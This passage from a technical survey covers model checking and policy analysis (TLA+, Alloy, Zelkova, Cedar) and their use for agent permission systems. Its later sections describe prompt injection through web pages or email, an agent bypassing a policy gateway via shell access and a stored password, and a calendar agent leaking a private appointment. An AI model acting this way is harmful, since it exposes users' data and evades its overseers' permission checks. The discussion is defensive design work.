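| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804, PlusCal | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background movement of data | 645, PlusCal | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
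| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939, TLA+ | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102, PlusCal | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223, PlusCal | No bug found, and one missed |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318, TLA+ | 1 bug, and a check of a risky optimisation |

The smallest model exposed as many bugs as the largest. Because the engineers had not checked any liveness properties, they missed a liveness bug in the lock-free data structure, which several processes can change without waiting for one another.

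People usually cite the DynamoDB case. Tim Rath, who created the database's replication design, had already tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had run it under heavy load for long periods. He had also written informal proofs, which caught several early bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed model in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines, found no fault in a small, complicated part of the algorithm, but it found that the wider algorithm could lose customers' data if a certain sequence of failures and recoveries was interleaved with other work. The shortest run that showed the bug had 35 steps.

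Newcombe and colleagues did not publish the model or the 35 steps, so outsiders can't judge how likely the sequence was. They say that Amazon's engineers have seen many combinations of events at least as complicated. A search that stopped at twenty steps would have missed this bug, although twenty steps would be enough to find most of the bugs that Cheng and colleagues found with Specula.

Another Amazon engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, started from a known bug that had passed several reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. He spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the model, and TLC found the bug in seconds. This is weak evidence that he would have found the bug without already knowing about it. Better evidence came when he added a fix that his team had already designed and reviewed, and TLC reached the same failure by a different route. The team had to design a stronger fix, which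 passed.

The same thing happened with Kafka, a widely used system for passing streams of messages between programs. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA+* quotes Jason Gustafson, who found four cases in Kafka's replication protocol that could have led to data loss. Kafka's developers had worked on the protocol for several years, and each time they thought they had fixed everything, they found another case. Gustafson's first repair also had a subtle bug, and he doubts anyone would have caught it soon without the model. A repair to a permission rule could easily introduce a bug in the same way, as the ban on self-approval did in the pairing design.

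At Amazon, Michael Deardeuff and Chris Newcombe separately modelled the same algorithm in quite different styles, and both found the same critical bug. Two models are a small sample, but the result is some evidence that finding an error does not depend on who writes the model or on a lucky choice of abstraction.

Newcombe and colleagues could not use the method to predict a collapse in performance. If a server pauses briefly, its clients may give up waiting and repeat their requests, which adds to the load and slows the server further. No step breaks a rule, and the system still makes progress, but customers find it unusable. An agent runtime that retries failed tool calls could collapse in this way while every permission invariant holds. They also had no way to confirm that the code implemented the checked design. They thought the models still improved the code, partly because a good invariant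 can become an assertion, a condition that the program tests as it runs.

### One bug explained from start to finish

Amazon described the effects of its bugs but said little about their mechanisms. *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+* (Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe, 2022) gives a fuller account. It models an outage in a Microsoft cloud service that relied on Cosmos DB, the company's globally distributed database. The outage affected thousands of subscriptions, and Microsoft took 28 days to identify and mitigate it.

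The service's front end saved a task in Cosmos DB, waited for confirmation, and then put the task's key on a queue. A worker took the key and looked up the task, but the lookup sometimes failed even though the write had succeeded.

Cosmos DB stores each item on several servers, and a new item takes time to reach them all. The service used a setting called session consistency, which gives a client a token when it writes something. The token marks a position in the database's log of writes. A client that presents the token when reading is guaranteed to see that write or a later one, but has almost no guarantee without it.

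In the model, let *t* be the position in the reader's token and *r* the position of the last write that has reached every server. A read must reflect the first max(*t*, *r*) writes and may or may not reflect later ones. The front end's write is number 1, so its token contains 1. Suppose the write hasn't reached every server yet, so *r* = 0. The worker has no token, which counts as *t* = 0, so max(0, 0) = 0 and the database may reply that the task doesn't exist. If the worker had the front end's token, then max(1, 0) = 1, and the database would have to return the task unless a server failure had destroyed it, which makes the token invalid.

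TLC produced this run as a counterexample. Microsoft's investigators had attributed the error to delay, because a recent change had made the front end write in one region and the worker read in another. Hackett and colleagues showed that the flaw predated the change. When both parts used the same region, the data normally arrived before the worker looked for it. Their fix was to send the token with the key, after which the model no longer produced the error.

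The complete model of Cosmos DB took 390 lines and two person-months, and the three people who wrote it never needed to work with the database's code. They included a Cosmos DB engineer and wrote the model after the outage, so it shows that a small model can explain a failure that had puzzled people for weeks, but not whether anyone would have modelled that particular exchange beforehand.

The Cosmos DB bug has the same structure as the booking agent's calendar flaw, though it has nothing to do with permissions. In both, one component passes a job to another without the information that the next check needs. The missing information was the session token in Cosmos DB and is the requester's identity and permissions in the calendar.

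### What Amazon uses now

The earlier Amazon articles said that engineers at every level got useful results from TLA+ within two to three weeks. But *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that when the practice spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn the language and become productive in it, apparently because it looks more like mathematics than programming. The earlier figure probably reflects the people who volunteered first.

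Amazon adopted P, a language in which a design consists of state machines that send one another messages, which is how its engineers already build services. The S3 team used P when it changed the service's consistency guarantee so that a program reading a file just after an update would always get the new version. Previously, the program might get the old one. Checking the design in P removed several bugs early and let the team attempt optimisations it would otherwise have considered too risky. P also seems well suited to agent runtimes, where an orchestrator, several agents and a set of tool servers exchange messages.

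In 2023 Amazon added PObserve, which checks logs from a running system to see whether the P model allows the recorded behavior. This technique, called trace validation, partly answers the question Newcombe and colleagues left open about whether code correctly implements the design.

Amazon also makes wide use of deterministic simulation, which has the advantage of testing the code itself instead of a model of the design. The program runs on a single thread inside a simulator that controls timing, message order and every other source of randomness. A test can make a participant fail at a chosen moment, and engineers can repeat a failed run exactly. However, they usually test only some of the possible orders, whereas a model checker covers every order within its bounds.

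Brooker and Desai reserve mathematical proof for critical security boundaries, such as authorisation and virtualisation. Amazon built Cedar, a policy language for authorisation, with proof in mind. The Firecracker team proved key properties of the software that separates a customer's virtual machine from the computer hosting it, and these properties hold whatever that virtual machine does. The virtual machine has the same role as the language model in the pairing design. These security boundaries are the part of Amazon's experience closest to an agent's permissions, and the company decided that a bounded search was not enough for them.

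Amazon still uses TLA+ in services including databases, computing and storage, according to *Fifteen Years of TLA+* (Brooker, 2024). Modelling also has benefits that a count of bugs would miss. Brooker quotes an earlier paper of his that described very precise documentation as perhaps the most useful role of TLA+. For Aurora, one of Amazon's databases, engineers modelled the commit protocol in both P and TLA+ and found a way to reduce a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half.

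### Intel, Microsoft and Google

Intel's experience comes closest to a comparison between hardware designed with TLA+ models and hardware designed without them. Lamport quotes a 2008 paper by Robert Beers about a new cache-coherence protocol, the rules that keep a processor's several copies of the same memory in agreement. A team modelled the protocol in TLA+ before the engineers wrote the hardware code. The team filed 45 formal issues, and a design lead credited it with finding "hundreds of bugs". The unit he worked on later had the fewest bugs per line of hardware code, even though it was new. Other units had different engineers and different problems, so the low bug rate can't be attributed entirely to the models, but few other reports make such a comparison.

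One bug in the areas the team had covered reached the finished chip. Beers attributed it to the team's accepting an unfounded claim that the affected logic would never interact with certain protocols. Modeling the pairing design without the shell commands that can edit the permission table would be the same mistake.

At Microsoft, Chuck Thacker and an intern modelled the memory system of the Xbox 360 games console and found a subtle bug. They reported it to IBM, which was supplying the chips. IBM replied that the bug couldn't happen, then conceded two weeks later that it was real and that IBM's tests would have missed it. According to Thacker, the chips would have deadlocked after about four hours of use.

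Cheng Huang, an engineering manager at Microsoft, told Lamport about his team's lock-free data structure, which had gone through careful design, a thorough review and days of stress testing. Team members modelled it in PlusCal only to practise the notation, and the checker reported a violation. Unlike the engineers in most of these stories, they did not choose the design because they were worried about it, so the result is harder to explain by selection and more telling as evidence.

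David Turner modelled the search engine Elasticsearch in TLA+ in March 2018 and found a bug that no user had reported. The developers fixed it in the next version. Some time later, a user still running the older version reported a strange failure with exactly the cause Turner had found. The case shows that long counterexamples found by model checking can occur in practice.

At Google, Shaikh (2024), in *Specifying BGP using TLA+*, presented a model of the protocol that connects the internet's networks and called it a first step towards checking network designs. Two years later, Johnson and Song (2026), in *Model Checking for Flexible Networking Protocols*, wrote seven TLA+ models of protocols that route traffic across the company's global network. They were looking for bugs caused by unclear specifications, unintended interactions between systems, and logical errors in the design. Using the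 models, they recreated several recent bugs and confirmed that the fixes worked. They also added a technique called state projection to TLC, to increase their confidence that the models covered enough of the protocols' behaviour. Recreating a known bug shows that a model includes the right details, but an engineer who knows the bug also knows which details to include, so finding unknown bugs is a better test.

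### Keeping a model and its code in agreement

The most informative report of failure comes from MongoDB, a database company that already used TLA+ with some success. In *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020) describe trying to validate traces from the company's main server against a model of how its machines learn which writes are safely stored. They hoped to run the check continuously and then extend it to all their other models, but they gave up after ten weeks.

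Recording the traces was the hardest part. A state in a model is a single consistent snapshot, but a MongoDB server does many things at once, and each activity locks different data. To capture a consistent snapshot, the tracing code had to hold several locks together, and taking them in the wrong order could freeze the server. It took about a month to find a safe place in the code to record each of the model's seven kinds of step.

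The traces then contradicted the model, partly because the engineers had written it to study one aspect of the design and had simplified the rest. For example, the model allowed only one leader at a time, while two real servers can briefly both act as leader. In a randomised test, the trace broke the model's rules after four steps, because the servers counted a newly added machine towards a majority before it had a durable copy of the data. This was a real error that MongoDB already knew about, and the remaining 2,683 steps went unchecked. Davis and colleagues added or changed 252 of the model's 345 lines to bring it closer to the code. This raised the number of states from about 42,000 to 371,000 and the checking time from two seconds to 14 minutes. They checked traces from five hand-written tests, and one passed.

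They stopped because each further model would have taken nearly as much work as the first. In a later retrospective, MongoDB (2025) advises engineers to make the model and the code match from the start and to model events that are easy to observe, such as network messages.

A second attempt at MongoDB took the opposite direction and worked well. Max Hirschhorn took the rules that mobile devices use to merge conflicting edits to a list, about 1,000 lines of code, and translated them into TLA+. TLC crashed on a case in which one user swaps two items while another moves an item. The cause was an infinite loop in the merge rules, which was also in the product, where years of use and randomised testing had not exposed it. Hirschhorn then generated 4,913 tests of the code, one from each run of the model. They covered all 86 branches of the merge code, compared with 18 for the 36 hand-written tests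 and 79 for a random testing tool after about eight million runs. The work took one engineer a month.

The merge rules were a good target because they form a self-contained function with clear inputs and outputs. A permission check in an agent runtime is often a similar function, which takes a requester, a tool and a set of permissions and returns yes or no. For such a check, generating tests from the model is probably more worthwhile than validating traces.

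Trace validation can succeed on a large existing program, though. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a Microsoft platform of about 63,000 lines of code, on which several cloud services depend. Adding the logging took about a day, compared with a month at MongoDB. The platform's existing test driver ran the machines in a fixed order, which let the engineers give them a single shared clock. Making most of the traces agree with the model took longer, roughly two engineer-months spread over four months, and much of that time went into adding features to TLC.

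Howard and colleagues credit their combination of methods with finding six bugs, all before they could affect production. Trace validation exposed a serious one, in which the system could wrongly treat data as committed after a machine had refused it. They revised the model until it matched the code, and from then on they changed the model before the code. An agent runtime that sends every tool call through one orchestrator should be closer to their situation than to MongoDB's, because the orchestrator already puts the calls in order. A runtime whose agents call tools independently would face more of MongoDB's difficulties.

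### What the record says about permissions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing their own projects. Lamport designed TLA+ and gathered most of his examples from users who liked it, and he remarks that companies seldom discuss their engineering process. Newcombe and colleagues say that TLA+ added significant value on all ten systems. That record is hard to interpret without knowing how many teams tried the language and dropped it, or how many models found nothing. No report compares a team that used a model checker with a similar team that spent the same time on extra review or testing. Rath and several others know their systems well and are convinced that ordinary methods would not have found their bugs, but they can't have observed what would have happened if they had used only those methods.

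Still, these reports are fairly strong evidence that model checking finds serious errors in designs that capable engineers have reviewed and tested, and that the work takes weeks. Huang's exercise and the Elasticsearch bug came from different companies, and both are hard to dismiss.

Applying this conclusion to permissions takes more care, because none of the bugs in these reports let someone gain authority they were not meant to have. The bugs involve lost data, deadlocks and stale reads, and they mostly arise when failures, recoveries and messages happen in an unlucky order. *Using TLA⁺ at Work* (2023), Andrew Helwer's account of a project to coordinate backups of a system's state, gives a typical list of modelled events: machines crash and recover from the last snapshot, connections drop and return, a leader fails and the others elect a new one, and permission to take a snapshot expires.

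Some permission flaws depend on the order of events. For example, an approval may outlive the permission behind it, or a runtime may restart halfway through an approval and lose the record of the user's refusal. The industrial record is good evidence for using model checking on these flaws, because exhaustive searches of event orders found the bugs at Amazon and Microsoft. It is weaker evidence for using a checker on rules that are wrong in every order, such as one that lets anyone with "pair" approve a request for "admin". A checker finds that flaw easily, but a careful reviewer might too, and nobody has measured the difference.

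Requirements are also less settled for agent systems than for databases. Database engineers agree that the system must not lose a committed write, and textbooks define the usual guarantees precisely. The designers of an agent runtime often have to decide for themselves whether a withdrawn permission should stay withdrawn, or whether an assistant may pass on part of its access. They may spend more of their effort choosing invariants than Amazon's engineers did, and a checker can't detect that an invariant is missing.

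### Bounded search, proof or simulation

These reports all either predate cheap machine-written proofs or barely mention them. In *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (August 2026), Helwer argues that such proofs remove the economic reason for settling for a bounded search. He says theorems about system correctness suit machine provers because they need many tedious steps but little deep mathematics. He adds that it doesn't matter much if no human can follow the proof, as long as people trust the program that checks it.

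He is equally doubtful about using a model to generate tests or check traces, because few existing systems are suited to either. MongoDB's ten weeks are evidence for his view, although Hirschhorn's month and the work on Microsoft's platform suggest that he is somewhat too pessimistic. He wants to run the unmodified program under complete control instead. Amazon gets this control from deterministic simulation, but has to adapt each program to the simulator.

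A simulator of this kind also has to save the program's state and return to it. Suppose a bug appears only after a program has received four particular bytes in a row. A tester who guesses all four at once may need up to 256⁴ guesses, or about 4.3 billion. If the simulator can save the state after each correct byte, the tester needs at most 256 × 4 = 1,024. Helwer finds no complete open-source tool that does all this. The existing systems that work below the level of the program also run everything on one processor core, so they can't reproduce errors that depend on how several cores share memory, which lock-free data structures like Huang's may contain.

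One reply to the argument about proof is that a faulty design can't be proved correct, and the industrial record supports this reply. The reviewed fix at Amazon and Gustafson's first repair of Kafka were both wrong, and both engineers needed to know how the fixes failed. A machine prover may show that a property is false, perhaps with an example. But a model checker's counterexample is short and expressed in terms of the design, so an engineer can read it without trusting or understanding anything else. Helwer doubts that being easy to understand is enough to keep finite-state checkers relevant.

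A second reply is that much of the benefit comes before any tool runs. Cosmos DB's engineers found a critical error in a new feature while still writing the TLA+ description, before writing any code. Munteanu's second model at Amazon exposed no bugs but cleared up several important ambiguities in the documentation. Helwer also grants this point and says the tools will always be valuable to people who want to think clearly about a design. The benefit is less certain if a language model writes the specification and the engineer only skims it.

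The same advances also make models easier to produce, as Specula's machine-written ones show, so easier proofs don't by themselves settle the comparison between search and proof. Tools for the two methods are also converging. *Multi-Modal Verification of Transition Systems* (Pîrlea, 2026) presents Veil, a single tool that combines testing, concrete and symbolic checking, and proof. With a tool like this, a team doesn't have to choose a method at the start. It can search a small version of its design until it finds no more counterexamples, and then try to prove the property for every size.

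That order makes sense for agent permissions. The rules are usually much smaller than a replication protocol, so the search is quick, and Amazon's use of proof for authorisation suggests that the extra step is worth taking at a security boundary. Simulation runs the real program, so it could reveal a flaw that exists only in the code, such as the web page that bypasses `Approve`, if its tests include someone using the page.

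## Earlier checks of permission systems with Alloy and automated solvers

Researchers have used Alloy or automated solvers to check phones, web browsers, and the access policies of universities and cloud services. An agent runtime could easily repeat some of the flaws they found. These checks are closer precedents for agents than the work at Amazon and the other companies, where the reported bugs did not involve permissions.

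### Phone apps that get around a permission

An Android phone resembles an agent runtime in that apps from many suppliers offer services to one another, and the operating system decides which calls to allow. In 2015, Bagheri, Kang and colleagues modelled Android's permission rules in Alloy, based on Google's documentation, in *Detection of Design Flaws in the Android Permission Protocol through Bounded Verification*.

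A developer protects part of an app, such as its address book, by naming a permission that callers must hold. Each permission has a protection level. Android gives a "normal" permission to any app that asks for it, leaves a "dangerous" one to the user, and reserves a "signature" one for apps by the same developer. Developers can also define permissions of their own. The model covers installing an app, removing one, and calling a component. One line decides whether a call succeeds:

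```
guardedBy[callee] in (caller.app.grantedPerms.t).name
```

It requires that, at time `t`, the caller's app hold a permission with the same name as the one guarding the component. The property was that every successful caller holds a permission at least as strict as the one the component's developer declared.

The Alloy Analyzer found a counterexample in about four seconds, using at most five objects of each kind. In it, a malicious app is installed first and defines a permission called, say, `READ_ADDRESSES` at the normal level, so it holds that permission. The address book app is installed next and defines `READ_ADDRESSES` at the signature level, but Android ignores this definition because the name is taken. The malicious app can then read the address book, since the check compares only names. An agent runtime that grants access by tool name would have the same flaw if two suppliers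 could each register a tool called `search`.

Bagheri and colleagues added a rule to refuse any app that defines a permission name already in use, but the analyzer found another attack that uses two malicious apps. One defines the permission and the other obtains it. The user removes the first app, which frees the name, but Android doesn't take the permission away from the second. When the address book app is then installed, the second malicious app can read its data. As with the ticket in the pairing design, the permission remains valid after the reason for granting it is gone. Android therefore also has to revoke the permissions an app defined when the user removes that app.

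The analysis found two other flaws. Temporary permissions to read part of an app's data remained after that app was removed. An app that lacked a permission could also trigger a protected component through another app that had it, which is how the booking agent moved the meeting.

These results are modest as discoveries. A security researcher had described the naming flaw in a blog post the year before, and other researchers had already published the delegation flaw. The flaw in temporary permissions was new, but only old versions of Android still had it. Stronger evidence comes from the naming attack, which Bagheri and colleagues built and which worked on both versions of Android they tried. They then examined 1,500 apps and found 161 that protected components with permissions they had defined themselves. Just under 5 percent of all the apps made any further check on the caller.

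### Redirects and links in web browsers

Five years earlier, *Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security*, by Akhawe, Barth and colleagues, presented a larger Alloy model, with about 2,000 lines covering browsers, servers, scripts and the messages between them. The weakest attacker in the model runs a website that the user visits. A stronger one can also read and forge unencrypted network traffic, and another can place content on honest sites.

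They checked two kinds of property. The first is that new browser features don't break guarantees that existing websites rely on, such as that a page on one site can't make the browser send a delete request to another. The second, session integrity, is that an attacker can never cause an honest server to take a sensitive action. To check session integrity, they recorded what caused each request in the model and looked for the attacker anywhere in the chain of causes.

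Akhawe and colleagues added five security mechanisms to the model, one at a time, with at most eight objects of each kind. All five had flaws:

| Mechanism | Lines added | Attack | Already known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin header, which names the site a request came from | 25 | An honest site sends a request to the attacker's server, which redirects it back. The header still names the honest site. | Yes |
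| Cross-Origin Resource Sharing, by which a site accepts requests from other sites | 80 | An older site redirects the browser's request for permission to the attacker, who grants it. | Yes |
| Referer validation, which checks the page a request came from | 35 | A user follows a link from an honest site to the attacker, who redirects the request back. | No |
| HTML5 forms, with new kinds of request allowed within one site | 20 | The attacker's page sends such a request to its own server, which redirects it to an honest one. | No |
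| WebAuth, a university login system | 214 | The attacker starts a login and gives the last link to a victim, who ends up logged in as the attacker. | No |

Four of the five attacks use a redirect, in which a server answers a request by telling the browser to send it somewhere else. Each mechanism worked if the browser communicated with one server at a time. The HTML5 flaw is the most telling, because hundreds of experts had reviewed the standard without noticing it, although Akhawe and colleagues concede that the document is too large to review easily. The working group adopted their fix. Twelve years later, *WebSpec* (Veronese, Farinier and colleagues, 2022) still described expert review of browser specifications as error-prone, because the documents are very long and new features interact with old ones.

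Once the base model existed, most of the mechanisms took well under 100 new lines to model, and the analyzer found each flaw within about eleven minutes. Confirming a repair was harder because the solver had to rule out every arrangement. With the HTML5 repair in place, it ran out of memory when the scope went above eight.

The equivalent of a redirect in an agent runtime occurs when a tool returns text and the agent responds by calling a different tool with the user's authority. A team that models each tool separately would miss this, just as reviewers who examined browser features one at a time missed the redirects.

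### When an earlier proof or check was wrong

The inventor of the Referer defence had already modelled it in Alloy and concluded that it was secure, but his model left out redirects and links between sites. Akhawe and colleagues also used Alloy and reached the opposite conclusion because their model included both.

Something similar happened with Android, which another group had modeled in Coq, an interactive theorem prover. They had proved security properties much like the one Bagheri and colleagues checked, but their model didn't allow an app to be installed if it defined a permission that already existed. Real phones did allow this, and the attack begins with installing such an app.

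Bagheri and colleagues avoided this mistake partly by leaving undocumented behavior open in their model. Google's documentation didn't explain what happens to granted permissions when the app that defined them is removed, so the analyzer tried every possibility. This can produce false alarms, and the flaw in temporary permissions was a false alarm for newer phones. It still seems the right default for an agent runtime whose specification exists only in prose. If the specification doesn't state whether an approval survives a restart, the model should allow both possibilities.

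Chord, a protocol for finding data on a network of computers with no central server, was admired and widely used even though its claimed proof was wrong. Each member of the network has a pointer to the next, forming a ring that is supposed to repair itself as members join and fail. The original papers listed "provable correctness" among Chord's main features, and the first paper won an award for its lasting influence. In *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (2012), Zave modeled the protocol in about 100 lines of Alloy and found that its first version was incorrect and that none of the seven invariants claimed for it held.

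One protocol failure can occur with only two original members. Each member also stores a second successor as a backup, which in a ring of two is the member itself. Suppose two newcomers join, one in each gap, and the original members point to them but haven't yet updated their backups. If both newcomers then fail, each original member switches to its backup and points to itself. This leaves two rings of one member each, which the protocol cannot rejoin.

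Zave found this sequence by working backwards by hand from a bad state until she had a complete run, and then used the Alloy Analyzer to confirm it. The analyzer could check networks of five to eight members but search only runs of fewer than five events, and a typical counterexample had about 20. A checker that follows long runs is better for flaws that take many steps to appear, and Zave recommended considering one.

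Critics replied that the flaws were either so obvious that every implementer had fixed them or too unlikely to matter. Zave (2016), in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces*, answered that at least one published implementation still had some of the original flaws. Nobody seems to know how often the flaws caused trouble in practice. The paper also gives a corrected protocol, with an informal proof for networks of any size and an automated proof for small ones. Amazon's developers said her original finding convinced them that formal methods could help with real distributed systems.

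### Comparing two policies

None of these models can detect a missing invariant. Comparing a policy before and after a change partly avoids this problem, because the earlier version takes the place of the invariant.

Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005), in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, built Margrave, a tool that reads policies in XACML, a standard language for access rules, and turns each into a decision diagram. The diagram is a graph of yes/no questions about a request, such as whether the user is a student or whether the action is "assign". Each path through it ends in permit, deny or "no rule applies". To compare two policies, Margrave merges their diagrams so that each path ends in a pair of results, one from each policy. It can then list every combination of request attributes for which the results differ.

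The Margrave example is a university's grading policy. Professors may assign both provisional and final grades, and students may receive final ones. Someone then adds teaching assistants and carelessly gives them the same rights as professors. Without being given a property to check, Margrave lists eight combinations that the new policy permits and the old one did not, and four of them involve final grades. An attentive administrator would catch the mistake, because adding teaching assistants shouldn't have affected final grades. But Margrave doesn't distinguish intended changes from unintended ones, so an inattentive administrator might miss it.

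Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on the policy of a working conference-management system. The policy had 50 yes/no variables. Margrave loaded it in about two seconds and compared it with another version in two milliseconds. They had first written XACML policies in Alloy, in the natural style, but Alloy ran out of memory on less than a third of the conference policy. Alloy has to represent users, roles and rules as objects, which isn't necessary for a fixed table of permissions.

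*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, Amazon's tool for checking its cloud customers' access policies. Zelkova checks whether one policy permits everything that another does. It translates each policy into a formula over a request's principal, action and resource. The formula is true exactly when the policy allows the request. It joins all the "allow" rules with "or", then adds "and not" for each "deny" rule.

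In their example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets anyone read anything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. With *a* fixed as "read", the formulas are:

```
X = (p = students AND r = exam)
    OR (p = assistants AND (r = exam OR r = answers))

Y = (r is in the course folder)
    AND NOT (p = students AND r = answers)
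```

To test whether policy Y permits everything policy X does, an SMT solver looks for a request that X allows and Y denies. An SMT solver extends a SAT solver with reasoning about text and numbers. Here no such request exists, so X is either stricter than Y or equal to it. Repeating the test with the policies swapped shows that X is stricter, because Y lets a stranger read the class list and X does not. Y therefore makes the folder public, which its author surely didn't intend.

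A property can be written as a policy too. Suppose the university wants to allow file reads only from its own network. An administrator writes a policy that permits file reads from that network and permits every other action from anywhere, and Zelkova checks whether the real policy permits anything more. In a sample of a million questions, it answered 99 percent within 160 milliseconds. If the solver runs out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova can't translate, Zelkova returns "unknown".

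Backes and colleagues give an example of a reasonable-looking rule that goes wrong. A message queue is meant to accept messages from one named source. One version of the condition requires the request to name that source. Another version, which differs by a single prefix, checks the source only if the request names one, so anyone can send to the queue by leaving the source out.

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk by practitioners who rebuilt a simple version of Zelkova, argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access policies. This may be true of most policies, which are simple. A rule of thumb could also catch this prefix, but someone would first have to know about the prefix.

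Amazon later found that most customers would not write any specification. Instead, it built a service that lists who outside an organisation can access its data, and the owner judges each entry. A team could do the same for an agent by listing every tool the agent can call and on whose behalf, then having someone review the list.

### A policy language designed for analysis

Zelkova was built for a language that had grown to suit millions of customers. Amazon's designers chose the features of a newer language, Cedar, with analysis in mind (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). A Cedar policy either permits or forbids a set of requests. Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it, and a single "forbid" overrides any number of permits. The order of policies doesn't matter because they can't change anything when they run, and every decision finishes because they have no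 general loops.

With these limits, any valid policy can be translated into a formula that a solver can, in principle, always settle. Translating and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average for the designers' example applications. In one of their examples, a to-do list application lets everyone create lists and see their own, except that interns may not create lists. Someone then rewrites this policy as a single rule. The solver compares the two versions and returns a request that they treat differently, in which an intern asks to see his own lists and the new rule accidentally denies it.

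Analyzing the policies is only useful if the software that enforces them follows the same rules. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains how the team checked that software. The team wrote a simple version of Cedar's main parts in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and proved properties such as "if any forbid policy applies, the answer is deny". The Lean models were 1,673 lines, about a tenth of the production code, and the proofs were another 5,714.

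Attempting the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, which checks a policy for mistakes before anyone uses it. One could have made the validator run forever, and the team thought testing would have had trouble finding it. They then ran millions of random policies and requests through both the Lean model and the production code to look for disagreements, and tested some properties directly on the production code. These tests found 21 more bugs. Ten were disagreements with the model in how the software decided requests or validated policies. In three others, the validator had accepted a policy that then failed with a type error. The other eight were in the code that reads and prints policies, and most of that code had no Lean model.

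The company had proofs about its design, but the tests still found five times as many bugs as the proving did. This suggests that an agent runtime's permission check needs both proofs and tests. The result isn't an argument against the proofs, since the tests relied on the model for the correct answers. The method should transfer well, as with the tests of MongoDB's merge rules.

### Putting a policy in front of an agent's tools

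In December 2025 Amazon announced Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that applies Cedar to agents. Amazon says it checks tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's own code. Customers can write the rules in Cedar or describe them in English for the service to translate.

A Cedar rule for the booking agent might look like this:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"booking",
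    action == Action::"MoveMeeting",
    resource
)
when { context.requester in resource.editors };
```

The booking agent may move a meeting only when the person or agent that requested the move is one of the calendar's editors. This fixes the original design, which checked only the booking agent's own permissions. Whether the rule protects the calendar in practice depends on the answers to three questions.

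Cedar's design resolves most inconsistencies in a policy, because Cedar always denies a request when two rules conflict. A rule can still be useless or broken, so the validator warns about conditions that can never be true. It also catches misspelt names, which can make a rule fail with an error while Cedar is deciding a request. Cedar ignores any rule that fails this way. That is safe for a "permit" rule, but ignoring a "forbid" rule may allow the action it was meant to stop.

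A permission rule can be consistent and still not match what its author meant. For example, the author might write `editors` out of habit when only a meeting's organiser should be able to move it. The rule is consistent, so no solver can flag it. In a blog post on analysing Cedar policies, AWS points out that most teams test a few cases, such as whether Alice can view a certain document, and that this catches only the obvious mistakes. Comparing versions and listing who has access work better, but a person still has to read the results. Checking the rule against the author's intent matters more when software translates it from English, because the author may never look at the Cedar version.

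A policy can't show whether every action an agent takes is checked against it. Cedar decides only the requests that an application sends to it. If the booking agent can also run shell commands, and the calendar's password is in a file on the same machine, the agent can move meetings without any request reaching Cedar. A gateway helps if the agent has no other route to its tools, which depends on networks and credentials. *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, a set of slides on a later version of Margrave, advises against analysing policies in isolation, since they exist as companions to systems. To check that no action bypasses the policy, the team needs to model the runtime's steps as well as its policies.

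### Instructions that arrive as data

Much of this work applies easily to agents. An agent's permission rules are usually a finite table of agents, tools and conditions. Margrave handled 50 variables in milliseconds on a 2005 computer. Cedar's language is restricted enough that a fixed set of policies can be analysed, even though questions about rights are undecidable in general systems.

A harder problem is that the older models sort parties into honest and malicious and keep the two groups separate. In the Android model, an app either belongs to the attacker or doesn't. Akhawe and colleagues assume that users may visit the attacker's site but never mistake it for an honest one. They explain that with no limits on behaviour, users could send the attacker their passwords, and no mechanism would look secure. A language model can mistake an attacker's instruction, planted in a web page or an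 email, for an honest one.

Assuming the agent might take any available action covers this case, but for some tools that assumption is too strict to be useful. An agent that may read private files and send email could always send the files to a stranger, so the check would fail for every design that allows both. The formal model needs to record what the agent has read. The web model's chain of causes is a good start, because it already tracks whether an attacker contributed to a request.

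Cedar has no memory of earlier requests, so the runtime would have to keep this record and supply it with each one:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource)
unless { context has trustedOnly && context.trustedOnly };
```

This rule blocks email unless the runtime reports that the agent has read only trusted material. The `has` test ensures that the rule also blocks email when the runtime omits `trustedOnly`. Without the test, the missing value would cause an error, Cedar would ignore the rule, and the email would go out if another rule permitted it.

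A solver can prove that no other policy overrides this one, but it takes the value of `trustedOnly` as given in the request. It does not check that the runtime sets the value to false after every untrusted page and keeps it false when the agent hands the job to another agent, because that depends on the order of steps. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) proposed a framework for policies whose environment changes in this way. A team would probably use a solver to check the rules and a model checker to check the steps that set values such as `trustedOnly`.

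## Formal analyses of agent tools and protocols

A rule that blocks email after an agent has read untrusted material works only if the runtime knows which material is untrusted. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that tools supply this information, and used Alloy to check a small design that relies on it. Other researchers have checked the protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, where no single team controls the whole design.

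### A calendar agent with labelled data

In an example from Doshi and colleagues, an agent resolves conflicts in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. The user books a private medical appointment that overlaps with a work meeting and agrees to move the meeting. The agent then emails a coworker about the change and mentions the appointment, even though nobody has attacked the agent and every tool works correctly.

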